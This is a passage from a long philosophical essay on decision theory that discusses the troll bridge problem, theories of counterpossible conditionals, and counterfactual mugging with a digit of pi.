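3. Arithmetic then proves both that crossing yields −10 and that it yields 10. It follows that arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. Arithmetic also proves that the agent does cross, because it can check the proof in step 2 and see that the agent's code responds by crossing.
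5. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
6. This shows that if C is provable, then C is true. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves C.

So the agent proves that the bridge will blow up if it crosses. If arithmetic is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing yields 10, so it wades. A commenter noticed that Demski's own derivation applies Löb's theorem while assuming that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. Applying the theorem to the whole conditional, as in step 6, avoids this.

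Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, not to its decision to wade. The bridge is safe only if arithmetic is consistent, and the agent can't prove that it is, so an agent that acts only on proofs has no grounds for crossing. But we would expect it to be unsure whether the bridge would blow up. The agent also seems to be treating the consistency of arithmetic as something it could change by crossing.

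The commenter who noticed the invalid step also objects that the result depends on a detail of the agent's code, since the proof seems to fail if the agent crosses by default instead of wading. Demski replies that the troll can also blow up the bridge whenever such an agent crosses by default, and the agent should again conclude that crossing is disastrous. He hadn't checked this version in detail. He also thinks it would be worrying if whether an agent acts sensibly depended on which default action its programmer had chosen.

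### Weighing the risk

One might expect an agent that used probabilities to do better, because it could cross without a proof that the bridge was safe. If it thought arithmetic was 99 percent likely to be consistent, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8. Probabilities do help with another problem that comes from Löb's theorem, the difficulty an agent has in proving that it will keep certain properties over time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that this obstacle doesn't affect agents that reason by probability.

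At the troll bridge, probabilities don't help the agent that Demski describes. It gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes, and it chooses as follows:

1. If crossing has probability zero, cross.
2. If not crossing has probability zero, don't cross.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff, and don't cross if they are equal.

The opening line is a form of the chicken rule, and it keeps the expected payoff of crossing well defined. This time, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that line. The agent reasons:

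1. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10, and that I cross.
2. I am certain of whatever is provable. So unless crossing had probability zero, I expected −10 from crossing and 0 from wading, and would have waded.
3. Crossing therefore had probability zero, and I crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

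The proof has made the agent certain that crossing would be disastrous, so it wades. It would do so however small the loss from an explosion. Suppose that loss were only 0.000001 and a safe crossing were still worth 10. The agent should then cross even if it gave the bridge only a one-in-a-million chance of staying up, because the expected gain of 0.000001 × 10 is ten times the possible loss. But it still refuses, because after the proof it gives the bridge no chance at all.

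The derivation assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real agent does. Demski claims that the agent only needs to accept the proofs it sees and eventually see this one. A commenter points out that an agent with a limited search might cross before finding the proof, and that Löb's theorem in its usual form doesn't apply to a system that can prove only finitely many things. Demski agrees that the details become more complicated. A limited prover can still apply a version of the theorem to itself, but it may not find the right proof. So the argument shows that many limited agents could end up refusing to cross, but it doesn't show that all of them must.

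Exploration doesn't help either if the troll counts a random crossing as a dumb reason. The agent can prove that if crossing is provably bad, it crosses only when it is exploring or when the chicken rule applies, and in both cases the troll blows up the bridge. Demski also claims that the result holds for agents based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. Such an agent might cross safely for years, getting 10 each time, then find a proof that crossing is bad and never cross again. Demski doesn't give a proof of this claim, so it is less well supported than the other versions.

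The logical agent refuses to cross whatever it expected at first, but the behaviour of a simple learning program that does no logical reasoning depends on its initial expectations. If the troll punishes random crossings, the program may never learn to cross, because every attempt goes badly. But if it starts out confident that crossing is a good idea, it crosses deliberately, gets 10, and keeps crossing.

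### Is it a mistake to refuse?

Demski thinks it is, at least for the agent that uses probabilities. He compares its reasoning to that of a chess player who sees that she could put her queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. But she thinks that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. She has judged the move by what kind of player would make it, before working out what it leads to. If she always reasoned this way, she might avoid a move only because it looked foolish, and her avoiding it might be the only reason it looked foolish.

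In the discussion that followed, Demski concedes part of this comparison. If the player has independent evidence that she is playing badly today, it makes sense to avoid moves that require skilful play afterwards. Her reasoning is circular only if her choice of the move is her only reason to expect mistakes. He allows that an agent that acts only on proofs may have an independent reason to avoid the bridge, because it knows it can't prove that crossing is safe. The agent that uses probabilities doesn't have this reason, since it could cross as a calculated risk.

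On this view, provable implication is the wrong conditional for choosing. Demski compares it to the "if" of EDT, because in both cases the agent adds the act to what it knows and sees what else must be true. In the smoking lesion problem, an EDT agent doesn't smoke because smoking is a sign of the lesion. At the bridge, the agent refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign that its arithmetic is inconsistent. One commenter agrees that an onlooker who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should expect an explosion, but argues that the agent, while deciding, should consider only what crossing would bring about.

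Others defend the agent. One puts its reasoning in ordinary words: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do, so the bridge will blow up. Another argues that an agent that relies on arithmetic has no independent way to rule out that arithmetic is inconsistent. If the agent's code implies that it won't cross and it then crosses, arithmetic *is* inconsistent. According to this argument, we find that absurd only because we don't really believe that arithmetic might be inconsistent, and anyone who wants the agent to think otherwise should give it a different logic.

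The defenders are right that the conclusion follows, and it is even true as a material conditional, since the agent doesn't cross. But the agent that took the five also relied on a conditional that was provable and true. A proof of the conditional doesn't settle whether the agent should use it to decide. A commenter compares crossing to casting a spell that only someone with a cracked soul can cast. Casting the spell shows that the soul is cracked but doesn't crack it. Demski reports that some supporters of proof-based choice nevertheless think it makes perfect sense for the agent to regard the consistency of arithmetic as under its control. He considers this the crux of the dispute.

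FDT seems to support Demski in the simplest version. Whether arithmetic is consistent doesn't depend on what the agent's function returns. If we set the function's output to "cross" and leave arithmetic as it is, the agent gets 10 if arithmetic is consistent, and it can weigh that against the small chance that arithmetic is inconsistent. The version with probabilities is harder, because the troll's response depends on which line of code made the agent cross. Supposing that the function returns "cross" doesn't tell us which line was responsible, and FDT has no rule for deciding this.

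Demski describes the result as a catch-22. Agents that reason by proof need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious counterfactuals, which are much more common than trolls, but agents with the rule refuse to cross the bridge. Measuring the length of proofs doesn't solve this, since Eisenstat originally meant the example as an objection to that approach. We could also accept that the troll bridge is too hard and that some agents will fail there.

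One commenter suggests that the agent should tell itself that it is generally reasonable, expect to be fine, and stop thinking before it finds the proof. Demski replies that the agent would need a way to know when to stop. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, but early conclusions are often unreliable. Stopping because it has noticed where the argument leads would be too late.

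Demski prefers an agent that learns the consequences of its actions from experience. After crossing many similar bridges safely, it would expect to get 10 for crossing the next one, even if its logic implied −10. He accepts that such expectations can conflict with what is provable, because an agent whose expectations always follow its proofs will refuse to cross.

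## If Hobbes had squared the circle: do impossible suppositions have definite consequences?

The agent at the troll's bridge accepts whatever its logic can derive from "I cross" as what would happen if it crossed. People seem to be more selective when they suppose something impossible. The standard example comes from Nolan's *Impossible Worlds* (1997) and concerns squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought he had done it, but Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that nobody can. Compare two claims:

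- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the Andes would have cared.
- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the Andes would not have cared.

The natural reaction is that the children would not have cared. They couldn't have known what Hobbes was doing in his study, and they had more urgent worries. If this reaction is right, an impossible supposition has some consequences and lacks others. Then there might also be a definite answer to what would follow if a program that returns A returned B instead.

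### Why the standard account makes both claims true

On Stalnaker and Lewis's account, a counterfactual is true if its then-clause holds at the nearest possible worlds where its if-clause holds. But Hobbes doesn't square the circle in any possible world. The claim that the children would have cared if he had is therefore true, because there is no possible world where he succeeds and they don't care. The claim that they would not have cared is true for the same reason. Vacuists accept this result for every counterpossible.

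It might look like an arbitrary convention, as if we could equally well count all these claims as false. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, argues that it follows from a simple picture of how counterfactuals work:

1. Whether a counterfactual is true depends only on the possible worlds at which its two clauses are true.
2. Worlds where the if-clause is false don't matter, because the conditional is only about what would hold if that clause held.
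3. If the if-clause is true at no possible world, there is nothing left to tell one then-clause from another. So all counterpossibles have the same truth value.
4. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have squared the circle" is true.
5. So all counterpossibles are true.

Williamson denies that this makes counterpossibles uninformative. Suppose someone isn't sure whether Plato and Socrates were the same person, and a friend he trusts tells him that if they had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. He can infer that they were different people. But a counterpossible can't be used in a proof just because it is true. On Williamson's view, it is true that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5. Andrew Wiles still couldn't have shortened his proof of the theorem by citing this counterpossible, because he would first have had to establish it.

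These replies don't help a program that knows it returns A. For a vacuist, every claim about what the program would gain or lose by returning B is still true, so the program has no way to rank B. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz concludes that FDT is doomed if its suppositions work like those in mathematical proofs, where anything derivable from a supposition counts as what would be true if it held.

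### Why some counterpossibles seem false

Williamson still has to explain why we want to deny that the children would have cared. He thinks we judge a conditional by imagining that its if-clause is true and asking whether we would then accept its then-clause. We picture Hobbes at his desk and decide that the children don't care. We then reject the claim that they would have cared, because we normally treat "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B" as rivals. We do this without considering that squaring the circle is impossible. The method is reliable when the if-clause is possible, but Williamson argues that it fails when the if-clause is impossible.

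His best evidence is a version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. Let p! be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p. A mathematician can argue:

- If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, because dividing it by any prime up to p leaves a remainder of 1.
- If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would not be prime, because it is larger than p.

She accepts both conditionals and concludes that p isn't the largest prime. If she had treated them as incompatible, she would have rejected one and lost the proof.

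Williamson also considers the claim that if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too. It sounds false, since two neighbouring numbers are never both divisible by 3. But 289 is 3 × 96 + 1, so if it were divisible by 3, then 1 would be too, and so would every whole number, including 290. We reject the claim only because we usually think of the fact about neighbours before we find the longer argument. In his view, when a supposition leads to two contradictory answers, we accept whichever we reach first.

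A program could easily make the same mistake. Suppose 0 stands for output A and 1 for output B, and the program returns 0. If it returned 1, then 0 would equal 1. Multiplying both sides by a million makes a payoff of nothing equal to a payoff of a million dollars. Reading the payoff table would give a more sensible answer, but the program would use that answer only because it found it first. We have already seen an agent take $5 instead of $10 because of the order in which it searched for proofs.

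Williamson compares counterpossibles to "Every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs." This sounds false, but it would be false only if some dolphin in Oxford lacked arms or legs, and there are no dolphins in Oxford. Logicians took centuries to accept such sentences as true, and he suspects that counterpossibles are similar.

He may be right about the English word "if", since the program's need to distinguish between counterpossibles doesn't show that ordinary counterfactuals do so. But a vacuist who wanted to explain how the program should choose would need another way to compare its options.

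### The cost of saying that some are false

In *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (2017), Berto, French and colleagues defend the common-sense view that some counterpossibles are true and others false. To do so, they give up a rule Lewis accepted, that if certain things would be the case, then whatever logically follows from them would be the case too. By this rule, any contradiction would lead to any other. For example, if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining, which they think is plainly wrong. They can still apply the rule when the if-clause is possible, as it is in ordinary counterfactuals.

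Williamson finds it implausible that conditionals follow one logic almost all the time and a much weaker one in rare cases, since people seem to evaluate them in the same way in both kinds of case. He also objects that the weaker logic makes the truth of a counterfactual depend on which names it uses. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are both the planet Venus. Berto and his colleagues accept that if the Morning Star were not the Evening Star, modern astronomy would be badly mistaken. But they deny that astronomy would be mistaken if the Morning Star were not the *Morning* Star, since the mistake would then be in logic. Williamson thinks counterfactuals are about things and not about our names for them, so swapping two names for the same planet should not change whether a counterfactual is true.

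This dispute matters for programs that have copies. Suppose that f and g name the same function, which a program and its copy implement in different programming languages. If we may swap the names, then supposing that f returns B is also supposing that g returns B, so the copy's output changes with the program's. If we may not, f might return B while g still returns A. Abandoning vacuism in a way that forbids the swap therefore threatens the link between the two outputs, which FDT depends on.

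Mathematical proofs are also a difficulty for Berto and his colleagues. Their logic allows the last step of Euclid's argument, from "if A were true, B would be true" and "B is false" to "A is false". But it doesn't guarantee that the two conditionals about p! + 1 are true. Williamson points out that mathematicians never check which impossible worlds are nearest before they trust a proof like this.

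Nolan rejects vacuism too, but he doesn't rely on such proofs. In his view, a good proof by contradiction differs from one that derives the claim that the Moon is made of green cheese because the good proof's steps are *obviously* valid. He relies instead on disagreements in logic, mathematics and metaphysics. Some set theorists accept an axiom that others reject. If mathematical truths are necessary, at least one side believes something that couldn't have been true. Yet each side can work out what would be true if its opponents were right, without concluding that everything would be.

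This shows that people can reason selectively from impossible assumptions, but the program's task is harder. Researchers have shown that several of the disputed axioms are consistent with the rest of set theory, if the rest is consistent. A set theorist can therefore drop her own axiom, adopt her opponent's, and reason as usual. The supposition "this program returns B" conflicts with the program's code and basic arithmetic taken together. Everyone accepts both, and the supposition doesn't determine which part of them to drop.

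### Nearness among impossible worlds

Nolan keeps the rule about nearest worlds but adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. Berto and his colleagues describe a simple version:

1. At a possible world, the usual rules of logic apply. For example, "A and B" is true only if A is true and B is true.
2. At an impossible world, each sentence simply has whatever truth value we give it. "A and B" can be true there even if A is false.
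3. For each if-clause, the model selects the worlds that are otherwise like ours but where that clause is true. A counterfactual is true if its then-clause is true at all of them.

We can now say that the children would not have cared, because in the selected worlds Hobbes squares the circle in his study and everything in the Andes is as it actually was.

For a program, take Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor who has run the same program. In fact, the program returns "both boxes", and the opaque box is empty. We want to know whether the box would have been full if the program had returned "one box" on this input. Here are three impossible worlds where it does:

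- **Linked:** the program returns "one box" wherever anyone runs it, and the opaque box is full.
- **Split:** the program returns "one box" in front of the boxes but "both boxes" in the predictor's computer, and the opaque box is empty.
- **Chaotic:** the program returns both answers everywhere, and the opaque box is both full and empty.

FDT's answer requires the linked world to be nearest, while CDT's answer fits the split world. Nolan suggests a condition, often called the Strangeness of Impossibility, that makes any possible world nearer than any impossible one. It doesn't help us choose among the three worlds, because all of them are impossible.

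Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno have proposed ranking impossible worlds by holding certain background facts fixed and counting the sentences in each world that conflict with them. The world with fewer conflicts is nearer. Ties go to the world that preserves more of the relevant inferences we can make by reasoning alone. Williamson doubts that such counting works when both worlds contain infinitely many sentences. *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?* derives a counterintuitive result from the proposal and notes that few others have worked out an account in any detail.

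Even if the counting worked, we would still have to choose which facts to hold fixed. If we hold fixed that the box is empty, we favour the split world, because the linked world conflicts with that fact. If we instead hold fixed that two runs of the same program on the same input agree, we favour the linked world. Causal theorists and supporters of FDT already disagree about which of these facts to hold fixed.

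Nolan's condition does matter if we change the if-clause to "the agent's decision procedure returns 'one box'". That clause is true in some possible worlds, where the agent runs a different program, and the condition requires us to use one of them. But an FDT agent that knows its own code may stay certain that it is running *this* function while supposing this. Kocurek points out that this certainty violates the condition, because the agent considers an impossible world when a possible one is available. Nolan says only that he is "tempted to impose" the condition, so we could drop it for such agents. But Berto and his colleagues use it to protect the logic of ordinary counterfactuals, so we would need another way to protect that logic.

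### Separating kinds of impossibility

Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, object that accounts like these put all impossibilities together. Water is necessarily H₂O, according to most philosophers, but we can suppose that it is something else and still reason by ordinary logic. They therefore sort worlds into three groups:

- Metaphysically possible worlds, where water is H₂O and gold has atomic number 79.
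- Worlds where such essential facts are different but classical logic still holds.
- Anti-logical worlds, where classical logic can fail and each sentence has its own independent truth value.

When the if-clause of a counterfactual is metaphysically possible, we evaluate the counterfactual only at metaphysically possible worlds. If the clause is metaphysically impossible but consistent with classical logic, we may also use metaphysically impossible worlds that obey classical logic. We use worlds that violate classical logic only if the clause is logically impossible. So we can suppose that gold had atomic number 50 and still draw ordinary inferences about whether it would be a metal.

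In the basic system, SCP, a model may select no world for an impossible if-clause, which makes the conditional vacuously true again. An extended system, SCP1, requires the model to select at least one world for every if-clause. In SCP1, it can therefore be false that if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children would have been cured.

The improvement for water and gold doesn't carry over to programs. Huang and Wen put the squared circle in the anti-logical group, and a false claim about a program's output seems to belong there too. In that group, we can't even infer "the box is full" from "the program returns 'one box' and the box is full". We could instead move mathematical falsehoods to the middle group and keep classical logic. But classical logic lets us prove from the laws of arithmetic and the program's code that it returns "both boxes", so any world where it returns "one box" must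 change a law or the code, and we would still have to decide what to change.

SCP1 leaves that decision open. It guarantees a world to look at, but the truth of the conditional depends on the values the modeler assigns to sentences there. Huang and Wen prove that both systems are decidable, which means a mechanical procedure can check whether any given formula is valid. But a valid formula is true whatever values we choose, and "if this program returned 'one box', the opaque box would be full" isn't valid.

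### Causal models with mathematical facts

A second approach needs no list of worlds. Kocurek includes Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley among philosophers who extend causal models to facts that could not have been otherwise. An arrow in such a model can run from a mathematical fact to something it explains. For the program in Newcomb's problem, the method works like this:

1. Draw arrows from arithmetic and the program's code to its output on this input. Draw further arrows from the output to the prediction and the agent's act, from the prediction to the contents of the box, and from the contents and the act to the payoff.
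2. Set the output to "one box" and cut the arrows that lead into it. Arithmetic and the code stay as they are.
3. Recompute only what lies further along the arrows. The predictor forecasts one-boxing, the box is full, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

No contradiction appears, because we never ask what arithmetic and the code imply about the output. This is essentially the graph that Soares and Fallenstein drew for two identical programs, and it shares the drawback that somebody must supply the arrows.

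The method does suggest an answer to another of Schwarz's worries. Suppose an agent chooses between a $1 bill and a $100 bill, and may later need a lift out of the desert. If it imagines its procedure returning "$100" now without holding fixed that the procedure returns "pay" in town, it might take the $1, thinking that the driver would leave it in the desert if it took the $100. In the graph, each input has its own output, and cutting the arrows leaves the shared code unchanged. The agent's response in town therefore stays the same, and the agent takes the $100.

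But sometimes we want two outputs to change together. Suppose the predictor tests the program on a description of green boxes, and the real boxes are blue. These are technically different inputs. If we treat their outputs as separate, like those for the bills and the desert, changing the program's answer about the blue boxes won't change the prediction. The colour seems obviously irrelevant, but the graph won't reflect that unless we build it in.

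### Changing what the words mean

In a third account, Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak explain impossible suppositions as changes in what our words mean. When we say "If Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets," we go back to an older use of the word "planet" and count again, without imagining that Pluto has grown. Similarly, we might let "square" cover a very good approximation when we suppose that Hobbes squared the circle, and the children still wouldn't care.

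To evaluate a counterpossible in this way, we pair worlds with interpretations of our words. We look for reasonable pairs that make the if-clause true and check whether they also make the then-clause true. Kocurek explains that for simple languages this method gives the same logic as impossible worlds, although the two approaches differ for richer languages. The advantage of using pairs is that every world involved is possible.

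Let "f" be our name for the program's function, which returns "both boxes". We can reinterpret "f" as the name of a different function, which returns "one box" on this input and otherwise gives the same outputs. The sentence "f returns 'one box'" is now true, and we haven't changed any mathematics. But there are still at least two worlds that we could pair with this interpretation:

- A world where the agent and the predictor both run the new function. The box is full.
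- A world where the agent runs the new function and the predictor runs the old one. The box is empty.

Kocurek accepts that only some interpretations are reasonable, and that which ones depends on the context. People are often good at judging this in conversation, but an agent that wants to know whether the box would be full needs a rule for choosing the pair, just as it needed a rule for ranking the linked and split worlds.

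### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

To choose under uncertainty, an agent needs more than a list of true counterpossibles. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the agent needs to know how *probable* a full box would be if its procedure returned "one box". Kocurek writes the expected value of an option *a* under FDT as a sum over all the states *s* that the world might be in:

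Σ P(*s* ‖ the procedure returns *a*) × V(*a*, *s*)

V is the value of choosing *a* in state *s*. The double bar means "on the supposition that", and the supposition may be impossible.

Schwarz doubts that such numbers can be probabilities at all. The axioms of probability require that P(not A) = 1 − P(A), and that whatever follows from certainties is itself certain. Suppose again that the program in fact returns "both boxes":

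1. While it supposes that it returns "one box", the agent must remain certain of elementary arithmetic. If it began to doubt whether 0 = 1, its calculations would be worthless.
2. If it also remains certain of its code, it is certain of facts that imply that the program does not return "one box". So this has probability 1.
3. But the agent is supposing that the program does return "one box", so this has probability 1 too.
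4. The two probabilities add up to 2, when they should add up to 1.

If other contradictions follow, the agent might also give probability 1 both to the box being full and to its being empty. The expected value would then depend on how many incompatible outcomes the agent happened to list. Schwarz adds that the problem threatens a theoretical argument for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped to adapt a theorem by James Joyce that derives expected utility maximisation from simpler rules about preference, but the theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities stay coherent under supposition. Williamson also considers weakening the laws of probability to allow impossible suppositions, but thinks this would be a very bad trade.

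Kocurek answers that the worry confuses two meanings of "not". The agent uses one in its own thoughts and may interpret it in an unusual way while supposing something impossible. The theorist uses the other to describe the agent from outside, and it always has its classical meaning.

Suppose a clerk sorts witness statements into two drawers. He puts every statement that contains the sentence "the light was red" in the first drawer and every statement that does not contain it in the second. Some confused witnesses have written both "the light was red" and "the light was not red", but their statements go only in the first drawer. No statement is in both drawers, and the proportions in the two drawers still add up to 1. The "not" that a witness writes is a word in the statement, separate from the "not" in the clerk's sorting rule.

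In the same way, an agent can suppose a contradiction, "A and not A", and give it probability 1, as long as "not" has the agent's sense. The theorist sorts the cases the agent considers into those where A counts as true and those where it doesn't. No case belongs to both groups, so "A and not A" still has probability 0 in the theorist's sense. The probability axioms hold without being weakened when we state them in the theorist's language.

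This is a good answer to the charge that the probabilities must be incoherent, but it doesn't determine what they are. Suppose we sort the cases where the program returns "one box" by whether the opaque box is full. Both of these assignments satisfy the axioms:

- The box is full in 99 percent of the cases. One-boxing is then worth $990,000.
- The box is full in 1 percent of the cases. One-boxing is then worth $10,000.

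Two-boxing is worth $11,000 to this program, so it should one-box on the first assignment and two-box on the second.

The answer also assumes that each case has a definite payoff. If "the box is full" and "the box is empty" are both true in some case, the theorist can give that case a probability, but it is unclear how much money the agent gets. To avoid this, the theorist has to confine the contradiction to the program's output so that the payoff stays definite. The graph does this by recomputing only what lies along the arrows, whereas a theorist who uses impossible worlds has to exclude the chaotic ones separately.

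### Learning which counterpossibles hold

Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how an agent could find the right arrows, and the same question arises for worlds and interpretations. Kocurek thinks the meaning-shift account offers a start, because we can learn some counterpossibles by considering what our words might have meant and working out what would then be true. This explains how we get from an interpretation to its consequences, but not how we know which interpretations are reasonable. Kocurek grants that this problem remains, though he argues that most human agents never need to suppose anything impossible when they choose.

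He also suggests that there may be no single ranking of worlds or graph that works in every case. We might instead train artificial agents to learn which ones earn the most utility across a range of typical problems. He would still prefer an explanation of how agents *should* assess a counterpossible, and the result of the training would depend on how we measured success. A causal theorist would use random experiments in Newcomb's problem. These would favour a graph with no arrow from the program's output to the prediction, for the same reason that the exploring agent learned from them to take both boxes. A supporter of FDT would instead compare whole agents and let the predictor examine each one before filling the boxes, in which case the agents whose graph had that arrow would earn far more.

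## A wager on a digit of pi: paying for a case known to be impossible

So far, the impossible supposition has been about the agent's own output, but an agent may also have to plan for a case that some other fact rules out. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a predictor who never lies and tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks a man for $100. If it lands heads, she gives him $10,000, but only if she predicts that he would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. The man learns of the game only then, and he will never play it again. Should he hand over the $100?

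Before the toss, his two possible policies were worth:

- Paying on tails: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950.
- Refusing on tails: $0, since he never pays or receives anything.

Now that he has seen tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, because paying neither brings him money nor is a sign that he will get some. An updateless agent pays because, as *Another attempt to explain UDT* explains, it still gives heads and tails equal weight after learning which came up.

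In the bomb case, too, calculating beforehand and calculating afterwards gave different answers, but a man who plans to take Left almost never sees the bomb. Here, the coin lands tails half the time whatever the man plans, so half of those who plan to pay lose $100.

Nesov rules out some easier reasons for paying. If the man had heard about the game earlier, he could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, but it is too late now. Some physicists think every outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so he might pay for the sake of a version of himself who saw heads. But Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in almost every branch.

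One commenter asks the man to imagine that the coin had landed heads and the predictor had told him, "I would have given you $10,000, but I found that you would have refused to pay." He would then wish he were the sort of person who pays. Another commenter answers that this no longer matters, since the coin has already landed and the man has lost.

A third offers a more familiar case. Two lottery tickets are left at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would feel that they owe Bob $100. But Bob has spent his own money, and you may want his help again, whereas the predictor has spent nothing and will never return.

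### A thousand people with one bank account

We can also approach the mugging through a series of variants of a problem named after the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh. In each variant, real people make the choice whichever way the coin lands. Suppose 1,000 identical copies of a person share a bank account. The predictor tosses a coin and gives green marbles to 999 of them if it lands tails, but to only one if it lands heads. She asks everyone with a marble whether the account should take a single bet that loses $100 on tails and wins $10,000 on heads. Because the copies are identical, they all give the same answer.

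Before anyone gets a marble, the bet is worth $4,950. But a copy who gets one concludes that the coin is 99.9 percent likely to have landed tails, and calculates the bet's value as 0.999 × (−$100) + 0.001 × $10,000 = −$89.90. If the copies reason like this, they refuse, and their account misses out on an average of $4,950 a game. As the share of copies who get marbles approaches 100 percent on tails and zero on heads, the value they calculate approaches −$100, as in the mugging.

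This supports paying, but the last step may matter. A copy could count only 1/999 of the loss as his own doing, because on tails he is one of 999 people giving the answer. The bet is then worth 0.999 × (−$100/999) + 0.001 × $10,000 = $9.90 to him, and he accepts. This method agrees with the calculation made beforehand as long as at least one person gets a marble on heads. In the mugging nobody does, unless the predictor simulates the man on tails and we count the simulation. If we do, the man can't be sure he isn't the simulation, and he has the same reason to pay that a follower of CDT had for leaving the $1,000 in a transparent box.

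### Which predictor did he expect?

The figure of $4,950 assumes that the man expected to meet only this predictor. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay. If *p* is the chance of meeting the second predictor instead of the first, a policy of paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33 percent.

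Some commenters reply that the man has now met the original predictor, so he can ignore the rival. Another objects that this is updating, and that if he uses what he has learned about who is in front of him, he should also use what he has learned about the coin. The updateless agent has a better reply: a rival who rewards refusers was no more likely beforehand than one who rewards payers, so the two possibilities cancel out. But this reply depends on what he believed at the start, which an updateless agent needs to know.

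### A digit instead of a coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, also from 2009, Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the man for $100. If it is odd, she pays him $10,000, provided that he would have paid had it been even. The digit is 8, so she asks him for the $100.

Someone who hasn't worked out a distant digit of pi can reasonably treat odd and even as equally likely, although logic already settles which it is. In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski call this kind of uncertainty about what one's beliefs imply "logical uncertainty". For a man who doesn't know the digit, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, as before. But once he has calculated the digit, he knows that the case in which he receives $10,000 is mathematically impossible.

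Nesov thinks this makes no difference. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* argues that if the coin is deterministic, the past and the laws of nature had already settled how it would land, so the 0.5 in the original calculation reflects only the man's ignorance. He was just as ignorant of the digit. A similar argument uses the example of an object in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe seems like ordinary ignorance, even though a calculation would end it.

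*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues for paying from the point of view of a programmer:

1. An AI can't calculate the millionth digit of pi. It has to write a program that will face the wager, will be able to calculate the digit, and will pass on its winnings to the AI.
2. All that matters about the program is whether it pays when the digit is even.
3. Writing a program that pays is therefore equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
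4. An AI that considers odd and even equally likely accepts this bet, so it writes a program that pays.

If the digit is even, this will be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4, and the program must still pay. An agent that updates on its calculations would refuse to pay in the program's place, but it would write a program that pays. If the agent could rewrite itself before calculating the digit, it would change how it decides.

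On the other hand, there is a possible world where the coin lands heads and the man gets $10,000, but no possible world where this digit is odd. So in the digit case he can't pay for the sake of someone he could have been. A commenter on the 2012 post adds that an updateless agent evaluates its policy across a fixed collection of possible worlds. The agent learns where it is in that collection when it sees tails, but learns what the collection contains when it calculates the digit. So it may be right to ignore the coin's result, but not the digit, when evaluating the policy. This is a principled distinction, but it doesn't help the AI in the argument above, which has to write the program before anyone has done the calculation.

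With a digit, it also matters how the predictor chose the wager. She might have known the digit and picked it because it was even, in which case nobody could have won. If the man thinks the chance that she did this is *c*, paying is worth *c* × (−$100) + (1 − *c*) × $4,950. This is positive unless *c* is above 98 percent, so only a very strong suspicion would give him a reason to refuse. A commenter suggests removing the suspicion by having the predictor toss a coin to decide whether an odd or an even digit will cost the man money, which also puts chance back into the problem.

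### What would he do if the digit were even?

If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the man would have done if it had been even. Suppose he is a program that calculates the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and pays if the result is even. If the predictor runs the program unchanged, the program gets 5 and never reaches the instruction to pay. Nesov has her replace the calculation with the answer "even" and run the rest. The program then pays, so she gives it the $10,000. This creates no contradiction, because the altered program is a different program.

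A commenter asks how this would work if the wager were about whether 1 is even. Nesov replies that a program's information about a distant digit comes from one small part of its code, whereas the fact that 1 is odd affects almost everything it does. Changing that fact would be much harder, but he sees no difference in principle. The commenter concludes that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even, and that the same is true for the digit. The answer depends on how the predictor makes the change, and an agent that knew her method could rewrite its own code to get the reward.

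We can determine objectively what the program would do if someone *told* it that the digit was even, by running it on that input. This is how Leong made sense of the driver's forecast in the hitchhiker problem. But this approach works only if the man relies on what he is told. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that if he checks the digit himself, he will find that it is odd. The predictor would then have to work out what he would do if his calculation had gone wrong, which is a question about a faulty reasoner.

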